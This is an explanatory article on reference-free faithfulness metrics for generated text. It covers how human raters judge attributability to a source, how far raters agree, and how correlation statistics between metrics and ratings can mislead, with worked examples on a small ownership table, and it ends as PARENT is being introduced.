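# Reference-free faithfulness metrics and how well they match human judgements of attributability

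## Sources, references and what raters mean by attributable

A reference-free faithfulness metric automatically scores how well a machine-written text is supported by its source, such as an article, table or passage, without comparing the text to a human-written model answer. Developers want such scores because language models write fluently but still add content that the source doesn't support. *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the field, reported that about 30% of the summaries from the best systems of that time had faithfulness problems. Checking for these problems by hand is slow. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2023) reported that even after long practice, trained raters spent over three minutes on a short description of a table and over four on a news summary, and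 five raters judged every text. A metric takes only a moment, but it can replace the raters only to the extent that it agrees with them, and assessing that agreement requires knowing what question the raters were answering.

### Three ways to score

The *source* is the article, table or passage from which a system generates a text. The *output* is the generated text to be scored. A *reference* is a text that a person wrote for the same source as an example of a good output.

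Metrics differ in whether they compare the output with the source, the reference or both. Gehrmann, Ruder and colleagues (2022) tested each option in *TATA*, using a dataset of the same name (Table-to-Text in African languages, usually written TaTA) that pairs tables from health and population surveys with descriptions in nine languages. Reference-based metrics compare the output only with the reference. The best known, BLEU and ROUGE, count the words and short word sequences that the two texts share. Reference-free metrics, which much of the literature calls quality-estimation or QE metrics, compare the output only with the source. PARENT, a metric for table descriptions, uses both source and reference.

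Nobody has written reference answers for new material, so only a reference-free metric works on it. *SEAHORSE* (2023), which introduced about 96,000 rated summaries in six languages, mentions that a system can also use such a metric while it runs to rank candidate outputs.

### When the reference strays from the source

BLEU and ROUGE rest on the assumption that the reference is the ideal text. *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation* (Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues, 2019) gives an example where it is not. A table from WikiBio, a collection of Wikipedia biographies, lists the musician Michael Dahlquist's dates of birth and death, his birthplace (Seattle) and his occupation (drummer). The reference adds that he played in the Seattle band Silkworm, which is true but appears nowhere in the table.

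One made-up output puts Dahlquist in "the California band Grateful Dead", which is false. Another describes him as a drummer from Seattle, Washington, which the table supports. The false text scores 0.79 on BLEU and 0.77 on ROUGE, while the correct one scores 0.73 and 0.70. The false text scores higher because it follows the reference's wording closely and is wrong only about the band. The correct text scores lower because it leaves out Silkworm, which no system could have learned from the table, and includes a birthplace that the reference omits.

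Dhingra and colleagues call such a reference *divergent*: it contains things that its source does not support. They found extra information in 62% of the WikiBio references, and WikiBio is no outlier. Other teams had raters judge references in the same way as system outputs, with these results:

| Dataset | Kind of text | References that raters found attributable |
|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Wikipedia | conversation | 16% |
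| TaTA | table description | 53% |
| CNN/DailyMail | news summary | 54% |
| *SEAHORSE* | summaries in six languages | 54% |
| QReCC | answers in a conversation | 88% |
| ToTTo | table description | 91% |

The figures for Wizard of Wikipedia, CNN/DailyMail, QReCC and ToTTo come from Rashkin and colleagues and leave out references that raters could not understand. The TaTA figure counts such references as failures, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

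The way people wrote the references seems to explain this. Those in CNN/DailyMail are highlights that journalists wrote to accompany their articles, and journalists may take for granted what readers already know. One highlight puts the football club Blackpool at the bottom of its league, a fact missing from the article. Contributors to Wizard of Wikipedia mixed facts from a document with their own memories and opinions, as they were allowed to do. ToTTo presumably does better because its annotators were asked to remove anything the table did not support.

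A system can be more faithful than the people it is supposed to imitate. On Wizard of Wikipedia, Rashkin and colleagues tested a model trained to stay close to the evidence. Raters found 92% of its understandable outputs attributable, compared with 16% of the references. Scoring this model by its similarity to the references would penalise it for staying close to the evidence.

Even a handful of faultless references covers few of the possible correct outputs, a problem that Haussmann (2025) stresses for tables in *The Challenge of Achieving Attributability in Multilingual Table-to-Text Generation*. One can write far more correct sentences about a large table than correct translations of a sentence, so a correct output may resemble none of the references.

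### Faithfulness and truth

*Faithfulness* means that the source supports everything in the output. *Factuality* means that the output is true of the world, whether or not the source supports it. An output can be faithful but false if it repeats an error in its source, or factual but unfaithful if it adds a true claim that the source does not support.

An output can be true but unfaithful to its source. Li and colleagues give the example of an article on Ebola and COVID-19 vaccines and a summary that includes the sentence "China has already started clinical trials of the COVID-19 vaccine." They count the sentence as factual, but the article doesn't mention China. This is an *extrinsic* error, which the source neither supports nor contradicts. An *intrinsic* error contradicts the source, typically by combining its material wrongly. For example, the article dates the Ebola outbreak to 2014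 and the vaccine's approval to 2019, and a faulty summary moves the approval to 2014. Extrinsic errors are often true, and earlier research that Li and colleagues review found that more than half of the unsupported names and other entities in machine-written summaries were correct. Some could give a reader useful background.

Rating protocols count additional information against a sentence even if it is true or valuable, as Dhingra and colleagues told their raters to do. This is practical because someone who has only the source can tell whether it supports a sentence, but often cannot tell whether the sentence is true.

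An output can also be faithful but false. Under the *SEAHORSE* instructions, a summary that repeats a factual error from the article should still pass. Rashkin and colleagues likewise had their raters disregard whether the source was correct or trustworthy. They regard support from a known source as necessary but not sufficient for good text, and leave the quality of sources to a separate check.

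Papers use "faithfulness" in different senses. Li and colleagues use it to mean agreement with world knowledge in open-ended tasks, such as writing a news story from a headline, where the input cannot contain everything in the output. This problem doesn't arise with summaries and table descriptions, since everything in them should come from the source.

### The "according to" test

*Attributability* is faithfulness as human raters judge it. Most of the rating work follows the definition in Rashkin and colleagues' framework, Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). In the simplest case, *s* is a sentence that anyone can understand on its own, given the time of speaking, and *P* is the part of the source that the system offers in support. Then *s* is attributable to *P* if a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to *P*, *s*".

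The generic hearer is an idealisation. In practice, a pool of raters applies the test, and they differ in what they know and how strictly they apply it. The test also allows some reasoning. If a passage *P* gives George Harrison's date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the release date of his first solo album, November 1968, then the sentence "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released" passes, even though *P* does not state his age. A harder case is a source that gives the running times of three films, 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the claim that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes. Besides adding the times, the hearer must know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that the claim concerns the cinema versions, so sensible people could disagree over whether the source supports it.

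Most sentences in a conversation do not stand on their own. "He was 25 years old" means nothing until one knows who "he" is and at what moment. AIS deals with this through the *explicature*, a term from linguistics for a paraphrase that keeps the meaning a sentence has in its context but makes sense without that context. The explicature of "He was 25 years old", after a question about Harrison's album, is the full sentence about Harrison quoted above. With *c* for the context and *E(c, s)* for the explicature, the complete definition has four conditions:

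1. The system supplies *P* along with *s*.
2. The meaning of *s* in the context *c* is clear.
3. *E(c, s)* is a statement that stands on its own, which rules out questions and commands.
4. A generic hearer would affirm "According to *P*, *E(c, s)*".

A summary or a table description has no preceding conversation, so its only context is the time, and the text has to be clear by itself.

Raters work in two stages. First they see the output without the source and say whether they can understand all the information in it. A caption that reads "Bradman scored 299" fails this stage because it doesn't say what he scored it in. If the output passes, the raters see the source and decide whether it fully supports the output. Rashkin and colleagues hid the source at first because people who can see it fill the gaps in a vague sentence without marking the sentence down.

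In the second stage, raters fail the whole output if it contains one unsupported detail, uses misleading wording or leaves out important context. For example, "late 1904" fails if the source dates the opening of the New York subway only to 1904. Under the instructions, which draw on a journalist's idea of accuracy, raters imagine that they wrote the source and consider whether they would accept the output as a fair account of it. Relevance does not matter, so a reply that misses the user's question can still be fully attributable.

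To test how much these choices matter, Rashkin and colleagues repeated the rating of 200 news summaries with variations: without the question about understanding, with a five-point scale instead of yes or no, and sentence by sentence. Every version ranked the summarisation systems in the same order, and none differed significantly from the original in agreement with experts. But the comparison with experts covered only 50 summaries, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

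### How the raters of TaTA and SEAHORSE applied the test

Gehrmann and colleagues adapted AIS for TaTA and made the first stage more lenient. Their raters could consult the table from the start, and rejected a sentence as not understandable only if they could not work out what it meant. A sentence that began with a stray "However" could therefore still pass.

At the second stage, everything in the sentence had to agree with the table, its title and its unit of measure, and a single wrong number or label meant "No". Raters could accept slight rounding, such as 3% for 3.5% or "two thirds" for 70%. They could also accept inferences from the numbers, as long as the sentence did not ascribe them to anyone. For example, "the result merits further study" was acceptable, but "Two men claimed that the results merit further study" was not. Raters could not accept explanations that were missing from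 the table. In one example from the instructions, a sentence that links differences in fertility to education and family planning is rejected because the table gives no reasons for the differences. A sentence that passes both stages is rated "understandable and attributable", or U+A. Haussmann trained and tested metrics on these ratings in 2025, and treats attributability as faithfulness to the source table.

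For *SEAHORSE*, raters answered six questions about each summary. They answered the first three, on whether it was comprehensible, free of repetition and grammatical, without seeing the article, and a "No" on comprehensibility ended the task. They could see the article for the other three. For question 4, on attribution, they judged whether "all the information in the summary is fully attributable to the source article", in the AIS sense, and could answer "Yes", "No" or "Unsure". Before starting, each rater had to do well on a sample from 109 summaries for which the research team had set the correct answers.

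### Five sentences about one table

Gehrmann and colleagues explain their dataset, TaTA, using one of its tables, which is small enough to check at a glance. The table is titled "Ownership of House and Land" and gives percentages of women and men aged 15 to 49.

| | Own a home, alone or jointly | Own land, alone or jointly |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 18 | 15 |
| Men | 40 | 34 |

Five invented sentences about this table serve as test cases, each needing a different kind of checking. The verdicts follow the TaTA rules.

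| | Test sentence | Attributable? |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | 18% of women own a home, alone or jointly. | Yes |
| S2 | Men are more than twice as likely as women to own a home. | Yes |
| S3 | 40% of women and 18% of men own a home. | No |
| S4 | Fewer women own land because of inheritance law. | No |
| S5 | Two in five men own a home. | Yes |

S1 restates a single cell almost word for word. S2 requires division. The word "twice" isn't in the table, but 40 divided by 18 is about 2.2, so the claim holds. The AIS instructions give a similar example, a caption that calls Albanians the largest ethnic group in a town. The caption counts as attributable because a reader can easily work this out from the population figures.

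S3 has the right numbers but matches them to the wrong people. The corresponding AIS example swaps the first-week sales of two albums, so it is not attributable. This is an intrinsic error. A method that only checks whether words and numbers appear in the source would struggle to detect it, because every number in S3 is in the table.

The table supports the first part of S4, that fewer women than men own land (15% against 34%). But it has nothing on inheritance law or any other cause, and one unsupported part is enough for the sentence to fail. Inheritance law may well be the true reason in the country concerned, in which case S4 would be factual but still not faithful.

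S5 expresses 40% as an exact fraction, so it doesn't need the allowance for rounding that "A third of men own land" would need (the table has 34%).

Under the original AIS procedure, some of these sentences might not reach the second stage. A rater who reads S1 before seeing the table could fairly ask which country's women it is about, and the AIS instructions reject a caption that gives numbers of Albanians, Serbs and Roma without naming a place. Small differences in wording can matter, as one of TaTA's own references shows. It begins "In comparison, men are more than twice as likely to own a home", and Gehrmann and colleagues cite it among the references that illustrate failures of attribution, which they trace to unclear referring expressions or added information. S2 makes the same claim but explicitly mentions women.

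### How far raters agree

The simplest measure is *pairwise agreement*, the share of cases in which two raters of the same output give the same answer. It overstates raters' reliability when one answer is much more common than the other. If two people each said "Yes" to 90% of outputs at random, they would still agree 82% of the time.

*Krippendorff's alpha* corrects for this. It is 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ, where *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected by chance, given how often each answer occurs. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the level of chance, and negative for anything worse. The table shows both measures for AIS, with its three tasks and four datasets, and for *SEAHORSE*.

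| Dataset | Task | Understandable: pairwise / alpha | Attributable: pairwise / alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| QReCC (AIS) | conversation | 0.96 / 0.91 | 0.89 / 0.76 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia (AIS) | conversation | 0.93 / 0.60 | 0.88 / 0.79 |
| CNN/DailyMail (AIS) | summary | 0.80 / 0.46 | 0.89 / 0.69 |
| ToTTo (AIS) | table description | 0.95 / 0.84 | 0.92 / 0.74 |
| *SEAHORSE* | summary | 0.93 / 0.49 | 0.73 / 0.47 |

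The *SEAHORSE* raters agreed on attribution in 73% of cases. "Yes" and "No" answers were about equally common, so chance alone would produce agreement in roughly half the cases. The alpha of 0.47 means that agreement was a little under halfway between chance and perfect. Agreement ranged from 68% for Vietnamese to 81% for German. English was near the bottom at 69%, so unfamiliar languages don't explain the disagreement.

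The AIS raters did clearly better, even on summaries. Several differences could explain this, and the published figures do not show how much each one mattered. The AIS team had nine people, who went through repeated rounds of feedback. Two of the three summarisation systems in the AIS study also copied some or all of their output from the article, and copied text is easy to check. *SEAHORSE* included summaries from some systems whose training had been deliberately cut short.

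Raters can agree with each other and still not apply the definition as its authors intended. Two of the AIS authors, acting as experts, rated 50 examples each from CNN/DailyMail and QReCC and agreed on joint answers. On attribution, individual raters matched the experts in 86% of cases for the summaries (alpha 0.61) and 78% for the conversations (alpha 0.54). On whether the summaries were understandable, alpha was −0.04, no better than chance. The experts were mostly stricter. For instance, when a passage mentioned only "mayer" and the output named John Mayer, the raters tended to accept the output and the experts did not.

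TaTA offers no comparable figures, because Gehrmann and colleagues collected only one rating per output so that they could cover more outputs. They instead compared the raters' labels with their own, and the raters reached an F1 score of 0.90 on references and 0.91 on system outputs. F1 combines the share of a rater's accepted sentences that deserved acceptance and the share of deserving sentences that the rater accepted. If half the sentences deserved acceptance, a rater who accepted everything would already score 0.67, so 0.9 is good but not as close to perfect as it looks. The scores are evidence that the raters had learned Gehrmann and colleagues' rules, but they don't measure how often two raters would have disagreed about the same sentence.

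## What a correlation with human ratings does and does not show

Once raters have judged a set of outputs, researchers can compare a metric's scores with the ratings, which they call *meta-evaluation*. They usually report one number, most often a correlation. That number depends on the metric, but also on how many of the outputs were bad, which systems produced them, how well the raters agreed and how the researchers grouped the scores.

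### The statistics, worked on five sentences

Suppose a metric gives the five test sentences the scores below. The scores are made up, but a metric that relies on shared words might produce similar ones.

| | S1 | S2 | S3 | S4 | S5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metric score | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Attributable (1 = yes) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

*Pearson correlation*, written *r*, measures how closely scores and ratings follow a straight line. If *x*ᵢ is the score of output *i*, *y*ᵢ its rating, and *x̄* and *ȳ* the averages, then

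*r* = Σ(*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)(*y*ᵢ − *ȳ*) / √[Σ(*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)² × Σ(*y*ᵢ − *ȳ*)²]

The correlation *r* runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation. Here the sum in the numerator is 0.14 and the two sums in the denominator are 0.228 and 1.2, so *r* is 0.27. It is low mainly because S3, the sentence with the swapped numbers, got a high score.

*Spearman correlation* applies the Pearson formula to ranks, with tied items sharing their average rank. For the five sentences it is 0.29. If the metric had given S1 a score of 9 instead of 0.9, Pearson would have risen to 0.41, but Spearman would have stayed the same because the order of the sentences would not have changed. *Kendall's tau* also uses only order. It counts the pairs of sentences that the metric and the raters put in the same order, subtracts the pairs they put in opposite orders, and scales the result to lie between −1 and 1. The usual version,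 tau-b, allows for ties and is 0.26 here.

With yes-or-no ratings, *AUC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is easier to interpret. AUC is the chance that a random attributable output scores above a random non-attributable one, counting ties as half. The example has three attributable sentences and two others, which makes six pairs. The metric orders four of them correctly, so its AUC is 0.67. Guessing would give 0.5. *TRUE* (2022), a comparison of 12 metrics on 11 datasets, reports AUC because AUC is based on scores for single outputs and needs no pass/fail cut-off.

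Balanced accuracy needs a cut-off. If sentences above 0.55 pass, the metric is right on two of the three attributable sentences and one of the two others, so its balanced accuracy is the average of 2/3 and 1/2, or 0.58. Lowering the cut-off to 0.45 raises balanced accuracy to 0.75. Choosing the cut-off on the test data therefore overstates how well the metric performs. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) advises tuning the cut-off on separate labelled examples.

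They also show why plain accuracy misleads when one answer is rare. They compared two automatic judges on 1,000 model responses, of which 83 broke a safety rule. Judge A caught 63 of the violations and wrongly flagged 133 acceptable responses. Judge B caught 47 and wrongly flagged 69. B has the higher accuracy, 0.90 to 0.85, and the higher F1, but a judge that never flagged anything would have an accuracy of 0.92. A has the higher balanced accuracy, 0.81 to 0.75. Balanced accuracy weights the two error rates equally, though, and a user who is more concerned about false alarms could still reasonably prefer B.

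A correlation does not show whether the scores are at the right level. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German, points out that an automatic grader that is too strict by a constant amount can correlate highly with human graders and still fail many answers that they would pass. The paper therefore also reports the average size of the error and the agreement on pass or fail.

### Single outputs and whole systems

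The figures so far compare metric and raters output by output, which gives *segment-level* agreement. For *system-level* agreement, researchers first average the metric scores and the ratings over all outputs of each system, and then correlate the averages. A metric can do perfectly at the second and almost no better than chance at the first. Take three systems with 100 outputs each, and a metric that returns only pass or fail:

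| System | Attributable outputs | Outputs passed | Passed among attributable | Passed among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 40 | 16 of 40 | 24 of 60 |
| B | 50 | 50 | 25 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| C | 60 | 60 | 36 of 60 | 24 of 40 |

The system-level correlation is 1, but within each system an attributable output is no more likely to pass than an unattributable one. Over all 300 outputs, the metric passes 77 of the 150 attributable ones and 73 of the 150 unattributable ones, which gives a balanced accuracy of 0.51 and a Pearson correlation of 0.03. This could happen if the metric responded to a stylistic habit that is more common in the better systems but unrelated to whether a particular sentence is right.

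A developer choosing between two models needs system-level agreement, but blocking bad answers before anybody reads them requires segment-level agreement. Evidence of system-level agreement doesn't establish segment-level agreement. Dhingra and colleagues, for example, tested PARENT both across systems and on pairs of texts.

In less contrived cases a metric carries some signal about each output, and averaging removes much of the noise. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compares human and machine ratings of how guarded chatbots' replies were. The correlation was 0.60 over single replies and 0.78 over the averages of the 25 models. Collot and colleagues give a formula for what survives the averaging. If a judge flags a share *TPR* of the true failures and a share *FPR* of the good outputs, then

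measured difference between two systems = (*TPR* − *FPR*) × true difference

Judge A would shrink a true gap of 10 percentage points to about 6, and judge B to about 5. With enough outputs, either judge would still rank the systems correctly. But the formula holds only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on every system. In the example with systems A, B and C, *TPR* equals *FPR* within each system, so the formula predicts no measured difference, and the perfect ranking came entirely from differences in error rates between systems.

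### How common the failures are

Suppose a metric's scores are normally distributed among attributable outputs and among failures, with the same spread but a lower average for failures. Let *d* be the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, *p* the share of failures, and *q* = 1 − *p*.

The difference between one random score from each group has mean *d* and variance 2. The chance that it is positive is therefore

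AUC = Φ(*d*/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For the Pearson correlation, code attributable as 1 and failure as 0. The covariance of score and rating is *pqd*. The rating has variance *pq*, and the score has variance 1 + *pqd*², where the 1 comes from the spread within the groups and the rest from the distance between them. Dividing the covariance by both standard deviations gives

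*r* = *d*√(*pq*) / √(1 + *d*²*pq*)

The share of failures appears in the second formula but not in the first. An AUC of 0.91 corresponds to a *d* of about 1.90, which leads to these correlations:

| Share of failures | AUC | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| 2% | 0.91 | 0.26 | 0.20 |

For a large sample without tied scores, the correlation in the Spearman column is √(12*pq*) × (AUC − ½), whether or not the score distributions are normal. Both correlations fall when failures are rare because most of the variation in the scores is then among good outputs, which all have the same rating.

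Fixed labels for the strength of a correlation therefore make little sense. *Judge's Verdict* (2025), a study of language models as judges, uses a scale on which 0.60 to 0.79 is "strong", 0.30 to 0.59 "moderate" and 0.10 to 0.29 "weak". The metric in the table, unchanged, would receive all three labels.

A metric with a higher correlation in one paper can even be worse at telling good outputs from bad than a metric with a lower correlation in another. Under the same assumptions, a correlation of 0.60 on data with 50% failures implies an AUC of only 0.86, which is lower than the AUC implied by a correlation of 0.49 on data with 10% failures.

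Real datasets do differ this much. In *TRUE*, the share of outputs consistent with their source ranges from 10.2% in one set of news summaries to 81.6% in another, SummEval. The imagined metric would have a Pearson correlation of 0.50 on the first set, 0.59 on SummEval, and 0.69 on a third set where 48.1% of outputs are consistent. So correlations from datasets with different failure rates cannot be compared directly.

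AUC removes this problem but not every difference between datasets. A single wrong digit is harder to catch than an invented paragraph, so the same metric may have a lower AUC where failures are subtler. The fall in correlation also partly reflects a real difficulty, because rare failures are harder to pick out. At a failure rate of 2%, with a cut-off halfway between the two averages, the metric in the table would catch about 17 of the 20 failures in 1,000 outputs but wrongly flag about 168 good outputs.

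### Mixing good systems with bad ones

Pooling outputs from very different systems can produce a high correlation even when the metric's scores are unrelated to the human ratings within each system. Suppose this is the case for a good system whose outputs are 90% attributable and a bad one whose outputs are 10% attributable, with equally many outputs from each. The metric's scores average 0.8 for the good system and 0.2 for the bad one, with a standard deviation of 0.1 for each system.

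Over the pooled outputs, the covariance is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, the variance of the ratings is 0.25 and that of the scores is 0.10. The Pearson correlation is therefore 0.76, although it is 0 within each system. This correlation and the pooled AUC of 0.90 are high only because the metric distinguishes between the two systems.

Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021) encountered this problem in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*. Their data combine 2,250 summaries by nine systems from two news datasets. Errors appear in 43% of the summaries in one dataset and 92% in the other. When they plotted the ratings against FEQA, a metric based on asking questions about the summary, the line through all the data sloped clearly upward, but the lines for each system on each dataset were almost flat. They therefore recommend a *partial correlation*, which in effect subtracts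 each group's average from the scores and ratings before correlating what is left. The partial correlation was 0.00 for FEQA and 0.20 for FactCC, an entailment classifier.

*HaRiM+* (2022), which proposes another metric for summaries, objects to this correction because metrics are not told which system wrote a text. But a metric can still respond to features that differ between systems, such as how much they copy. The pooled correlation fairly describes how well a metric sorts a mixed set of outputs from those particular systems, but a developer who wants to find the bad outputs of one system needs the correlation within that system.

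Pooling across sources has a similar effect, because some sources are harder than others. DiIanni and Deutsch (2025), in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, examined a dummy metric for translation that predicts quality from the source sentence alone. It gives every translation of a sentence the same score, so it cannot separate good translations from bad ones. Its correlation with expert ratings was 0 within each source sentence, but its pooled Pearson correlation was 0.262, well above BLEU's 0.149.

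These results qualify an earlier recommendation to use pooled Pearson correlation. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, compared 12 ways of correlating scores with ratings on 32 metrics. Pooled Pearson separated the metrics best and ranked them most consistently across two halves of the data. But the dummy metric shows that even a very stable statistic can give high scores for the wrong thing.

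Pooling can also hide agreement. In *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (de Gibert and de Gibert, 2026), an annotator ranked three translations of each sentence from best to worst. For translation into Spanish, Kendall's tau between these ranks and the COMET metric averaged 0.42 within sentences, but its magnitude was only 0.18 over the pooled scores. The drop is unsurprising because each rank compares a translation only with the other two translations of the same sentence.

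### Noise in the ratings as a ceiling

Even a perfect metric cannot correlate perfectly with ratings that contain random error. The *reliability* of a set of ratings is the correlation one would expect between them and a second set from equally many new raters. The attenuation formula, which goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman, then says

observed correlation = correlation with the true values × √reliability

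so that the ceiling for any metric is √reliability. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) and *SCRIBE* (2026) both compute such ceilings before judging their models.

For yes-or-no ratings, Krippendorff's alpha is approximately the reliability of a single rating. *SEAHORSE* has an alpha of 0.47 for attribution, so the ceiling on a metric's correlation with one rater's answers is about 0.69. A metric that correlated at 0.8 with the true values would correlate at only 0.55 with that rater's answers. More raters raise the ceiling. If one rating has reliability *R*, the average of *n* ratings has reliability *nR*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*R*). Five raters per *SEAHORSE* summary would raise the reliability to 0.82 and the ceiling to 0.90. TaTA has only one rating per output, so we can't calculate its ceiling this way, and it is unclear how much higher a metric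 could score than the 0.66 correlation reported for STATA, Gehrmann and colleagues' own metric.

The ceiling on a model's correlation with average human ratings can be much higher than the correlation a single rater reaches. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) distinguishes the two. Eighty raters scored the fluency of language learners, and their average had a reliability of 0.979, so a perfect model could reach a correlation of 0.99. But a single rating had a reliability of only 0.371, so one trained rater would correlate with the average at about √(0.371 × 0.979) = 0.60. A model with a correlation of 0.65 would beat a typical rater but still be far below the ceiling.

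A metric can correlate poorly with human ratings even when the raters agree with each other. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), nine people rated 300 short answers, and their ratings had an average pairwise correlation of 0.967. Scores from two small language models acting as judges correlated with the average human rating at only 0.275 and 0.340.

Noise can also hide a metric's mistakes, according to Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond correlation*. On an entailment dataset with five human labels per item, alpha was 0.70 between individual people and 0.72 between the human majority and a language model of that time, so the model looked as good as a person. On the 58% of items where all five people agreed, the model's alpha with them was 0.83. The human alpha on those items is 1.00 by construction, so comparing the two figures overstates the model's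 weakness. Still, the model mislabelled some items on which all five people agreed, and the overall alpha did not show this. Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting agreement separately for items with more and less disagreement among raters.

### Why three or four systems are too few

A system-level correlation has only one data point per system. With three systems, a metric that orders them at random matches the human ranking one time in six, and Kendall's tau can only be 1, 0.33, −0.33 or −1. With four systems, a Pearson correlation of 0.90 has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.45 to nearly 1 by the standard approximation. Rating more outputs from the same systems makes each system's average more precise but adds no data points.

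*Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization* (2025) reports system-level tau values for single tasks that are all 1.00, 0.33 or −0.33, as one would expect from rankings of three systems. Most metrics get 1.00, and the paper presents this as a sign of their reliability. The agreement among metrics adds little evidence for that, since they may all reflect the same obvious gap between a strong and a weak system.

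Having 16 systems helps, but the estimated correlation can still be very imprecise. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) reports a 95% interval of −0.09 to 0.84 for the tau between one version of ROUGE and human ratings on SummEval, which has 16 systems and 100 rated summaries from each. Most of the agreement also came from easy comparisons, between systems with clearly different scores. BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words in the output and the reference, had a tau of 0.77 over all pairs of systems but 0.42 over the fifth of pairs with the closest scores. Developers mostly compare close pairs like these, because a new system is seldom much better than the last.

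The same happens with reference-free metrics. Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022), in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, found that DAE, an entailment metric, ordered 80% of all pairs of SummEval systems correctly. Among systems that paraphrased freely and were mostly faithful, it ordered 38% of pairs correctly, which is worse than chance, though this result rests on few systems.

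### Uncertainty, ties and the choice of statistic

The most common advice for estimating uncertainty is to resample the rated outputs at random with replacement, recompute the correlation, and repeat this thousands of times to see how much it varies. Tiwari did this 5,000 times and got an interval of 0.178 to 0.491 around the correlation of 0.340. This overlaps heavily with the interval for the other judge, so the order of the two is less certain than the point estimates suggest. For system-level correlations, Deutsch and colleagues propose computing the metric's averages over the whole test set, not only the part that people rated, which requires no extra human ratings. This narrowed their intervals by 51% on one dataset and 16% on another.

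Ties matter a great deal when comparing single outputs, though hardly at all when comparing system averages. When raters answer only yes or no, many outputs for the same source have the same rating, and if they all do, a correlation within that source is undefined. Translation researchers have used a pairwise accuracy that treats small differences in score as ties and gives credit for correctly predicted ties. DiIanni and Deutsch found that a dummy metric that uses only the translation came sixth of 26 by this measure. They propose correlating the differences between scores for the same source, pooled over all sources. This put the dummy 16th, but one extreme score can distort the result. For yes-or-no attributability, AUC is a simpler remedy because it never compares two outputs with the same rating, and it can be computed within each system.

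To judge how well metrics rank whole systems, translation researchers have moved from Pearson correlation to counting correctly ordered pairs, and then to *soft pairwise accuracy*, as *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (2026) recounts. For each pair of systems, they run one significance test on the human ratings and another on the metric scores, and the metric gets credit of 1 minus the difference between the two *p*-values. A metric therefore loses little credit for misordering two systems that people could barely separate. *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (2024), which introduced the measure, found it more stable than simple counting when there were fewer systems or ratings. A 2026 shared task on speech translation used it for systems and Kendall's tau within each source for single outputs, as *Why We Need Speech to Evaluate Speech Translation* (2026)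 describes.

In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) call soft pairwise accuracy a heuristic, because a *p*-value does not measure the size of a difference. They prefer to use metrics alongside human raters rather than replace them. In their method, people rate a small sample of outputs from two systems on the same sources, and the metric scores these outputs and many unrated ones. The estimated difference between the systems is the metric's average difference on the unrated outputs, plus a correction for how much the metric's scores differed from the human ratings on the rated ones. A weight on the metric's scores reduces their influence if they are uninformative.

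On translation data, 95% intervals from a language-model judge alone contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. Intervals that combined the judge's scores with human ratings contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than those from human ratings alone. The share of human ratings that a metric makes unnecessary is roughly the square of the correlation between its score differences and the human ones. A correlation of 0.6 would reduce the number of ratings needed by about 36%, and one of 0.3 by only 9%.

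## Word overlap with the table: PARENT and PARENT-T

The way to check an output against a table that takes the least computation is to count the words they share. This works well for tables whose cells hold names, dates and short phrases that a description would normally repeat, such as the infoboxes of Wikipedia biographies. It works less well for TaTA's tables of percentages, as the test sentences show.

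### Table F1

Gehrmann and colleagues used the simplest version, Table F1, as a baseline on TaTA. Let *T* be the set of words in the table's cells and headers, and *G* the set of words in the output. Then

precision = |*T* ∩ *G*| / |*G*|

recall = |*T* ∩ *G*| / |*T*|

and F1 combines the two as 2|*T* ∩ *G*| / (|*T*| + |*G*|).

The home and land table has 13 different words and numbers, ignoring the title, punctuation and percent signs: "women", "men", "own", "a", "home", "land", "alone", "or", "jointly" and the four percentages. S1 ("18% of women own a home, alone or jointly") has nine, all in the table except "of". Its precision is 8/9, its recall 8/13 and its F1 0.73. S3, which swaps the men's and women's figures, has an F1 of 0.64. The correct sentences S2 ("more than twice as likely") and S5 ("two in five") get 0.40 each, and S4, with its unsupported remark about inheritance law, gets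 0.29.

Gehrmann and colleagues counted word pieces instead of whole words, using the tokeniser of the multilingual model mT5, so that the metric would work in every language. The scores therefore depend on how the tokeniser splits text in each language. In TaTA's training data, the average Table F1 of the references is 0.16 in English and 0.31 in Yorùbá, although the tables are the same.

### How PARENT is computed

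Dhingra and colleagues proposed PARENT (Precision And Recall of Entailed N-grams from the Table) in 2019 to handle divergent references. It compares *n*-grams, sequences of *n* consecutive words, for *n* from 1 to 4. It is designed to credit an output for correct material that the reference omits, and not to penalise it for leaving out reference material that the table does not support.

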